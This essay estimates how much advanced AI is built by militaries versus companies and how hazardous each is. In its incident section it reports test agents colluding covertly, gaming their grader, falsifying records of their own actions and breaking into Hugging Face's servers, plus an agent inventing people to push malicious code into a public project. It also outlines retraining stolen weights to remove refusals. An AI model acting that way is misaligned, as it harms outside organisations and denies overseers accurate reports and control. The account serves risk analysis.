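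Famous dual-use technologies are a biased sample. Historians and policy writers remember a technology as dual-use when it had a striking military application, so lists of these technologies contain many weapons. They leave out products that did great harm without any military use. In 1984, for example, a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the same broad industry that had discovered the nerve agents tabun and VX, but the leak involved no weapon or military attack. The lists also omit secret programmes that never came to light and the many military projects that harmed nobody.

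Any estimate of the hazard ratio, r, must also count those harmless projects. To compare the danger of military and civilian systems, one would have to divide the number of disasters in each group by the number of comparable systems in it, and a list of disasters gives only the first number. Such a list is evidence about the chance that a catastrophe has a military origin, and a list of who made the discoveries is more relevant to the military share, but r can't be calculated from either.

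The answer also depends on the reference class, meaning the past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to advanced AI. Armed forces caused nearly all the deaths from weapons of mass destruction, with the religious group Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo underground as a small exception. If advanced AI is more like an industrial hazard, Bhopal suggests that the danger would come from a company. General-purpose technologies such as steam power and electricity developed mainly in civilian use, and some of their worst effects, such as the warming caused by burning coal, came from ordinary commerce over many decades. Self-spreading software has caused harm both through a student's mistake and through an exploit stolen from an intelligence agency.

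AI has something in common with each of these groups, and no statistical test can determine which is the best comparison. A forecaster who expects a deliberate attack will compare AI to weapons, while one who expects an accident will compare it to Bhopal, so the choice of group already shapes much of the forecast.

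## Who builds the most capable AI systems

The history of dual-use technology suggests that civilians will build most advanced AI. Since 2017, researchers have also counted AI projects, models and computer chips. These counts allow a rough estimate of the military share, q, but leave out secret programmes.

### Early counts of AGI projects

*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) identified 45 active projects that aimed to build AGI, most of them in universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Both surveys came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. Most of the increase came from better searching, since the later survey found that at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017. Of the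 72 projects, 39 were at least partly in private companies and six in publicly traded companies. Universities had 15 and governments had three.

Fitzgerald and colleagues looked through the field's main journal and conference papers, searched the web and databases of companies and computer code, and read what each project had published about itself. They recorded a military connection if a military body housed the project, funded it or worked with it, even on basic research with no planned use. Nine projects met this loose standard. Six were at American universities, mostly with research grants from bodies such as DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. Two were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had worked with a military medical institute. The ninth, Cyc, belonged to a Texas company and had helped US defence agencies analyse terrorism. The researchers found no sign that any military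 was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes.

If the test is who directs the work, few if any of the nine were military programmes. The closest case in either survey was a project at DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's main defence research agency. The project appeared in the 2017 survey but became inactive after its leader left.

The surveys are decent evidence that no military was openly trying to build AGI in 2020, but they provide little evidence of who had the most capable systems. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not tell whether 61 of the 72 projects had military connections, though they thought many probably did not. They used only public sources, searched mainly in English, and treated secret programmes as out of scope. They also left out groups working on deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, unless those groups said they wanted to build AGI. They counted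 every project equally, although the largest had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest. Two of the four largest, OpenAI and DeepMind, went on to build frontier models, while the other two were academic attempts to simulate the brain.

A forecast from the same period has proved more accurate about capability. *Who will have the AI edge?* (Ivers, 2017) summarised an argument by Mary Cummings of Duke University. Like Patrick Sullivan, she thought that private research could outpace the military's. She noted that car makers and software firms spent far more on research than aerospace and defence firms, and she worried that governments would come to depend on these companies.

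### Models and computing power in 2026

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable AI models released in 2025. Companies produced 87 of them, or 91.6%. Five came from companies and universities working together, one came from a university alone, and the report lists two as "other". OpenAI released the most, with 19, followed by Google with 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba with 11.

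The research group Epoch AI chooses the models for this dataset, using criteria such as record-setting performance, historical importance and citations. A classified model can't set a public record or collect citations, so the dataset would almost certainly omit it. The totals also change as Epoch adds models. The printed edition reports 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China in 2025, while the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, reports 59 and 35.

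Computing power is harder to hide than a model, and its ownership has shifted from governments and universities to companies. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that companies held less than 40% of the AI supercomputing power in their data in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share held by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. The power of the leading company machines grew by a factor of 2.7 each year, compared with 1.9 for the leading public machines. By March 2025, the largest known public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the power of the largest known company machine, xAI's Colossus.

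El Capitan is at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, so part of the public share is close to military. Most of the public share isn't, because it also includes universities and civilian research centres. The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputers. Pilz and colleagues thought they had captured government machines better than company ones, because governments usually publicise their projects. That would make the true civilian lead larger than 80% to 15%, unless there are many secret government machines.

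Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies rent much of it to others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates who uses the chips by combining power figures that developers disclosed with financial filings and studies of large data centres. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The median estimates for December 2025 were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's superintelligence laboratory and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI (also known as xAI).

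Those five add up to about 6.1 million, a little over a third of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. Most AI chips are therefore used for something other than training or running the leading laboratories' models, such as recommending videos, serving business customers or running models for governments. Ownership data doesn't show how chips are used, so these statistics would count a military project that rented chips from Amazon or Microsoft as commercial.

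### Company spending and the Pentagon's budget

For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested far more money for AI and autonomous weapons than in any earlier year. It sought $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and the supply of forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The year before, it had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Nearly all of the new money would go through the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million in 2026.

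This money would add little to q, because it would mostly buy drones. The Pentagon's acting budget chief told reporters that the funds for drones and counter-drone weapons were "all going into existing systems and technologies". A drone that finds its own targets may kill the wrong people, but it is not a general-purpose model and could not design a pathogen.

The Pentagon has requested $29.5 billion for what it calls the AI Arsenal initiative (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). DefenseScoop describes the plan as a set of highly secure data centres and supercomputers for all the armed services. The Colossus supercomputer had an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and used about 300 megawatts in March 2025. If the Pentagon spent the whole sum on similar hardware, it could buy about four such machines, which together would use about 1.2 gigawatts,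 compared with the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The initiative could therefore give the American military enough computing power to train large models of its own, although it could also use the machines to run companies' models on secret data or simulate weapons.

Much of this money may never arrive. The Department of War's (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists $350 billion outside the regular defence bill. The administration wants Congress to approve it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass some budget laws by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) notes that most of the drone money depends on reconciliation. So does all of a $4.2 billion request for government-owned computing, according to Defence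 Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moves nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into regular funding, including $9.4 billion for missile defence, but leaves about four-fifths of the total to a separate law. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make 'Tradeoffs' For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* that without that law, "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast".

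Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. That is nearly nine times the Pentagon's combined requests for drones and supercomputing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts worldwide capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year.

The nine-to-one ratio is only a rough guide, because the companies' figure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, while the Pentagon's includes aircraft and boats. The Pentagon had also only requested its money, while the companies already have theirs. A fairer comparison is between the $29.5 billion for AI Arsenal and the roughly $50 billion that, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI alone has committed to computing in 2026. Even this somewhat overstates OpenAI's lead, because OpenAI mostly rents its chips by the year, while the Pentagon would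 keep the machines it bought. Still, OpenAI is outspending the largest military computing plan ever made public, and at least four other companies are using computing power on a similar scale.

### China

Military and commercial development are harder to separate in China. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) described state involvement in Chinese AI as "ubiquitous". In 2021, for example, the search company Baidu worked with the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory on a language model with 260 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Government investment funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000, according to Quartz's summary of the AI Index. Private investment in Chinese AI was $12.4 billion in 2025, compared with $285.9 billion in the United States.

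China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015. It encourages companies and universities to share technology, staff and facilities with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and opens some military research to civilian use. Chinese law also requires organisations to help the state's intelligence work when asked. A Chinese company therefore has less freedom than an American one to refuse a military customer.

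However, state money and legal pressure don't make every Chinese model military. Alibaba builds its models mainly for businesses and software developers, and gives many of them away. The government investment funds are more like industrial policy than weapons contracts, since they support firms that may never work for the army. Chinese models made up 30 of the 95 notable models in 2025, or about 32%. That figure is best treated as an upper limit on China's contribution to q, because it counts every Chinese model as military.

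The public record suggests that the PLA, like other armed forces, adapts models that companies have trained. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers at Chinese military institutions had built a tool called ChatBIT from one of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so anyone could download and retrain it. The researchers trained it further on military dialogues and intended the tool to gather intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta said its terms prohibited military use, but it had no practical way to enforce them. In 2025 Reuters found references to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in PLA purchasing notices.

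These cases show interest in such tools and experiments with them, but not dependence on them in combat. They also show why a military might not train its own frontier model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that since January 2026 the best models with published weights have been about four months behind the best closed ones. A military that accepts that delay can start with a nearly up-to-date model for free.

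In May 2026, Emil Michael accused China before a Senate subcommittee of "distilling" American models, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon's $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. Distilling means training a new model on an existing one's answers, at a fraction of the original cost. He said the copies lacked the original safeguards and could help someone make cyber, biological or chemical weapons. Michael was defending a very large budget request, so he had a reason to stress the threat. If he is right, though, some of the most dangerous Chinese systems are derived from American commercial products.

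Hannas and colleagues worked from Chinese-language sources but admitted that they might still have missed an important development in a provincial laboratory or "hiding in plain sight".

### Could a secret programme exist?

Counts based on public information would miss a successful secret programme, just as the public record once lacked GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography. Fitzgerald and colleagues tried to estimate how many projects they had overlooked. They found six that had been active in 2017 without a public presence, and inferred that about six more might be hidden in 2020. But the six they found were young companies that later wanted publicity, so they can't be used to estimate the number of programmes whose sponsors never intend to reveal them.

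Frontier AI needs enormous physical resources, unlike GCHQ's work, which needed only a few mathematicians. The size of the known developers indicates how large a rival would have to be.

| Requirement | Scale at known developers | What outsiders might notice | How a state might hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 0.6 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents each in late 2025 | Factories produce more chips than known buyers receive | Buy or rent them through a cloud company |
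| Power | 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI, enough for about 1.5 million American homes | New substations, power lines and cooling equipment in satellite images | Use part of a site that also serves ordinary customers |
| Money | About $50 billion for OpenAI's computing in 2026 | Large unexplained rises in public spending | Spread the cost over classified budgets |
| Staff | Thousands of people at the largest laboratories | Well-known researchers leave their jobs and stop publishing | Employ them at a contractor, or recruit people who have never published |

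A project as large as one of the five American developers would need about 4% to 10% of the world's AI computing power. Stanford HAI notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, so analysts can estimate total production and compare it with known sales. The estimates are too rough to account for every chip, and smugglers have moved Nvidia chips into China despite American export controls. A shortfall of several hundred thousand chips would be much harder to explain than one of a few thousand.

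Electricity and money also limit a secret project. The NSA's data centre in Utah, which the public knew about before it opened, was designed to use 65 megawatts, about 3% of OpenAI's consumption. The United States has recently spent a little over $100 billion a year on intelligence, and a secret programme that matched OpenAI's computing budget would take nearly half of that.

Researchers can also reveal a secret programme by dropping out of public view. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A halt in publishing is weaker evidence for AI, because leading companies now publish much less and a researcher who stops publishing may simply have joined one of them. But if dozens of prominent engineers left those companies for no known employer,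 their colleagues would notice.

Satellite images and chip counts are good ways to find a project the size of OpenAI, but they might miss a smaller one that copied known methods. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company supercomputers had about ten times the computing power needed for the largest final training runs. El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's computing power, which by that measure was about twice what such a run needed. In principle, the nuclear weapons laboratory that openly owned El Capitan could have trained a frontier-size model on it.

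El Capitan's owners would first have needed to know how to train a frontier model. A final training run follows many experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more of its development computing in 2024 for experiments and other research than for final runs. A laboratory without the leading companies' unpublished methods would have to repeat much of that work or steal the results. El Capitan's owners would also have had to set aside the nuclear simulations for which they built it. A secret model slightly behind the frontier is plausible, but one well ahead of it would require better ideas than the companies have, as well as the computing power.

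Further training of a company's model is much easier to hide than training a new model from the beginning. An intelligence agency that obtained a model's weights by contract, by theft or from a public website could retrain the model on classified material, train it to stop refusing harmful requests, and reward it for breaking into practice networks. This takes far less computing power than training from the beginning, and it can happen in a data centre that looks ordinary from the air. The model's most dangerous skills and goals would then come from the agency, although its general ability came from the company.

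The hidden-programme objection therefore has little effect on q if only models that a military trained from scratch count as military. If adapted company models also count, the effect is large, because nobody outside the agencies knows how many exist.

### A range for q

No military programme appears among the developers of the 95 notable models of 2025. If those models were a random sample of all advanced systems, the military share would be below about 3% with 95% confidence. But the sample omits secret military systems, so the estimate needs an allowance for them.

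Suppose there are N known frontier developers, all civilian, and a probability p that one secret military programme has matched them. If each developer counts equally, the expected military share is:

**q = p / (N + 1)**

With 12 known developers and p between 10% and 30%, q is between 0.8% and 2.3%. Even if such a programme certainly existed, q would be only 7.7%. Raising q to 20% would take three such programmes, each with its own chips, power and staff. The values of p are guesses, but they would have to be very wrong for military programmes to make up a large share of the frontier. With some allowance for the AI Arsenal plan and for a government takeover of a company, a range of 1% to 5% is reasonable.

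Lowering the threshold to include capable cyber agents would raise q, because these specialised systems cost much less than frontier models. But it would also bring in more civilian systems, including openly published models and products from small companies, so the range would rise only to perhaps 5% to 15%.

Including company models that armed forces have adapted makes a bigger difference. Nobody has published a count of these models, so this estimate uses invented numbers. If 12 developers each offered civilians three distinct versions of their best model, and armed forces used another four to 12 versions, the military versions would make up 10% to 25% of the total. Adding the programmes that militaries run from the beginning gives about 10% to 30%. Counting users instead of versions would give a far lower figure, since OpenAI alone serves around a billion people.

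The last column of the table gives the hazard ratio, r, above which a military origin would become more likely than a civilian one.

| What counts as military | Range for q | r needed for a military origin to be more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models that a defence or intelligence body funds and directs | 1–5% | 99 to 19 |
| The same, but with less capable cyber agents included | 5–15% | 19 to 6 |
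| Military frontier programmes plus company models adapted for military use | 10–30% | 9 to 2.3 |
| Military frontier programmes plus every Chinese model | 33–35% | About 2 |

The estimate for the narrowest definition is the most certain, because chips, power and money all limit how many full-scale military programmes could exist. The 10% to 30% estimate is much less certain and the most likely to rise, because an army can adapt a company's model more cheaply and quickly than it can build its own.

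## Where dangerous capabilities and incidents have been observed

Counts of developers help estimate the military share, q, but the hazard ratio, r, depends on how the systems behave. Companies now publish test results and accident reports for their most advanced models. The public record of military systems is older and mainly covers mistaken shootdowns, false alarms and disputed strikes.

### Dangerous abilities that companies have reported

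In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical, its highest level of dangerous capability. Large AI companies define in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

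By 7 August, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical cyber abilities, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It had released its first model at High, the level below, only in February. Astra got a perfect score on a test of attacking known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in Astra's training data, so it wrote a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on the new test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also set Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it broke into both using flaws that nobody had reported. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI, also reports a large improvement, with Astra solving 86 of 226 difficult challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solving 34.

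These examples cover fewer systems than the "many" in OpenAI's definition, so outsiders have to take part of the judgement on trust. A company may also gain from making its product sound powerful, but marketing is unlikely to fully explain OpenAI's judgement. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted access to its most advanced cyber functions, which probably cost the company money.

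Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and CB-2 covers one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 decision is mainly a precaution, as Anthropic wrote of a similar model, Claude Mythos 5.1, that it was hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold.

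Experts who tested Opus 5.5 for CB-2 found that it struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented research because it relied on papers' abstracts, and made errors that non-specialists missed. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, noted that the judgement depends heavily on labour-intensive human testing. MCNAIR knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since May 2026.

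The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides an outside check on cyber abilities. It builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, and counts how often a model completes an entire attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. An attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of computers that run industrial equipment. The table combines results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

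| Model | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 attempts | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | None reported |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank the models closely, because three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The models' progress is clearer, since they went from never finishing either range to finishing both within a few months. The ranges were easier than real targets, because nobody was defending them and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. These results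 date from spring 2026, before Astra.

### Company agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the agents' logs. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

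OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone on a hacking exercise. Some of the exercises were impossible because of design errors. About 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many worked together on tricking the program that would score their work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. METR judged that their main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked, more than to steal answers.

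The agents didn't need this information, because they had already worked out the answers to their exercises. But they assumed that the scoring program would check how they got those answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached credentials and some internal data. According to an account included in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently related to hacking exercises. Soon after the attack, the cybersecurity news site The Record reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or software. When Hugging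 Face staff tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, the models' safety filters blocked some of the work.

The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions, but this may not have been a full loss of control, since OpenAI could presumably have shut them down if it had known what they were doing. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) said it discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Many of the agents had stopped on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had first emerged in OpenAI's research systems more than two months earlier, and that OpenAI considered the breach as much a failure of alignment (the match between a model's goals and its developer's) as of security.

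METR's investigation also had limits. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR said this removed nothing important beyond the omissions it marked. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. The investigators also admitted that they made some editing and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders.

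AISI also had an incident later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but thought that harm had sometimes been avoided only narrowly and through human vigilance.

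AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to measure the agents' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits. But some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI could not yet tell to what extent the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

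Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed attacks on real systems by models in testing. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that three Anthropic models, including Mythos 5, broke into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, and that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had estimated the risk that its models would cause catastrophic harm through unintended behaviour as very low. In August, it raised that estimate to low because the recent incidents had made it less certain.

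The companies say they have since improved their models, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI designed a test based on the Hugging Face attack that gave models a very hard exercise and the opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But AISI found in September that, in simulations, Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber filters off. OpenAI's training may have stopped the kind of misbehaviour the company already knew about without changing the models' general tendency to misbehave. If so, a company's tests of past failures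 are poor predictors of new ones.

These incidents are direct evidence that commercial models can act against their developers' intentions and harm outsiders, but weaker evidence about ordinary commercial use. In the OpenAI and AISI cases, people had told the agents to practise hacking and had removed safeguards, so the incidents resemble accidents on a weapons range more than the failure of an office assistant. Dubber and Lazar expected the most urgent danger to come from military cyber agents, but companies turned out to be building agents with similar skills, partly to measure the danger.

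### Accidents with older military automation

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that can identify targets and fire missiles with little human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

A British military inquiry found in 2004 that the Patriot had mistaken the Tornado for an enemy missile that homes in on radar. The system's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly had probably failed. The crew had the authority to stop the Patriot's missile, but they had about a minute to decide and no training in spotting this kind of false alarm, so they had little chance of knowing that they should. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon,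 concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve many more, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. Nobody was hurt. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

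Neither system was AI in the modern sense, since both followed rules engineers had written. They are useful evidence about how people supervise fast machines, but not about whether a learning system will pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Petrov had time to think and grounds to distrust a new system, while the Patriot crews had neither, so a human check is much less useful when the person has only seconds to decide.

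A fair comparison should include similar civilian automation. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after flight-control software, responding to false readings from a faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people, compared with three in the Patriot shootdowns. But the shootdowns happened within eleven days, whereas airlines had flown the 737 MAX for nearly two years before regulators grounded it. The Patriot may have been more hazardous per hour of use, even though the civilian system killed far more people because many more relied on it. The same could be true of advanced AI if r is high and q is low.

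### AI and autonomy in recent wars

The clearest claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. In 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued retreating soldiers the year before with drones and autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2. The panel said these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, read the report as suggesting that the Kargu-2 had operated fully autonomously. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected its own target or killed anyone in the fighting, and the manufacturer denied that the drone attacks without an operator's decision.

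There is more testimony about Gaza, where the main issue is how people used software that recommended targets. The Israeli military has acknowledged using a system called the Gospel to help find targets. The most serious allegations concern another system, Lavender. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, and that a sample check had found about 10% of the identifications were wrong. The military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently.

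The officers' accounts are detailed but anonymous. Later in 2024, Human Rights Watch reviewed the military's digital tools and warned that they relied on faulty data and rough approximations that could contribute to unlawful attacks on civilians. Its review used public material, not the software's output or records of individual strikes. The military's use of automated tools is well established, but the number of people who died because a tool was wrong is unknown.

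An AI tool can also contribute to many deaths even when it works correctly. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israeli intelligence had used AI to analyse phone calls and find the approximate location of a Hamas commander. The air strike that killed him in October 2023 also killed more than 125 civilians, according to the monitoring group Airwars. If the report is right, the software worked as its users intended and the deaths resulted from a human decision to bomb a crowded area, so they would not count as an AI accident or loss of control.

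Scott Sullivan noted reports that American forces used Claude in the war with Iran. These reports are evidence that a commercial model had a role in combat, but not that it chose a target or caused a particular death. To attribute a mistaken strike to AI, an investigator would need to know what the model had produced, what other intelligence the analysts had, and why a commander approved the attack, all of which armed forces normally classify.

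### Whether autonomous weapons could cause a global catastrophe

Maas and colleagues examined whether military AI could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world within a few years. They thought it unlikely that autonomous weapons alone could do this in the near future. By 2017, armed forces had 49 types of weapon that could attack targets without a human operator. Most debate had concerned the legality and ethics of these weapons rather than how many people they could kill.

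Cost is not the main obstacle to mass killing with drones. Maas and colleagues cite Anthony Aguirre's estimate that a small armed drone could cost $100. If half the drones fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death would cost $400. Killing a million people would then take two million drones and $400 million, which a large state could easily afford. Alexey Turchin was more sceptical, and thought drones would have to cost less than $1 each before fleets large enough to cause a global catastrophe became practical.

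Maas and colleagues placed more weight on limited production. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world would buy only about 2,000 military attack drones over the following decade. This argument is much weaker now that Ukraine's government has reported making about two million drones in 2024 alone. But those drones mostly needed human pilots, and Ukrainian forces used them gradually against soldiers. A global catastrophe would require someone to use a similar number against civilians in several regions.

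Another argument, which has held up better, is that a government that wanted to kill a million people could already use nuclear weapons. The argument is weaker for governments without nuclear weapons, or for one that wants to kill a particular group inside its own borders. Maas and colleagues identified genocide, mass repression, and drones that carry chemical or biological weapons as possible exceptions that need more research.

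They considered the combination of AI and nuclear weapons much more dangerous, and outlined six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. No known nuclear crisis has begun with a modern AI system, so these risks, like the more convincing false alarm that Turchin and Denkenberger feared, are inferred from how nuclear forces work and from old near misses.

### How secrecy biases the comparison

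Companies report their models' dangerous abilities and some of their failures because customers, regulators and their own safety policies require it. Outsiders also test these models. AISI's published evaluations cover company models and openly released models, but no military systems. A military programme might run the same tests, but it has no reason to announce that its model has reached a dangerous level and strong reasons to keep that secret.

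Secrecy could have a large effect on the public record. For example, if each serious incident in a secret military programme had a 10% chance of becoming public, and there had been ten such incidents, the chance that the public would know of none would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. An absence of reports would therefore be unsurprising even if military agents often misbehaved.

Secrecy hides some harms better than others. The British government was bound to investigate when an ally shot down one of its aircraft, and the dead crew's families wanted an explanation. The Soviet Union could keep a false alarm secret for years when it hurt nobody. Civilian deaths in enemy territory are usually visible, but AI's role in them is not. The military record is therefore better on deaths from friendly fire than on near misses, although near misses would be the most useful evidence about loss of control.

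Companies also have reasons to conceal failures. The Hugging Face attack might have stayed secret if the agents had reached only OpenAI's own computers, because there might have been no outside victim to speak publicly. Schneier suggested that the attack would have caused an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. A government that agreed would have a strong reason to hide a similar incident involving its own AI agents.

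### Implications for q and r

The company and AISI results support a low q under the strict definition. The most dangerous abilities on record belong to commercial models, which is consistent with the earlier range of 1% to 5% for military frontier programmes. However, the results don't rule out a secret model with similar abilities.

The recent agent incidents provide much less evidence about r. At least three of the roughly 12 known frontier developers, or about a quarter, have disclosed that their models attacked real systems. A single military programme with the same risk would have about a 75% chance of having had no such incident. We would therefore expect to know of no military case if r were 1, even without secrecy. With secrecy, the lack of a known case is also compatible with a much higher r.

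Armed forces have used automated and AI-assisted systems to kill people, usually on purpose and occasionally by mistake. The clearest cases of advanced AI acting against its developers' intentions have come from companies, and none of these is known to have caused a death.

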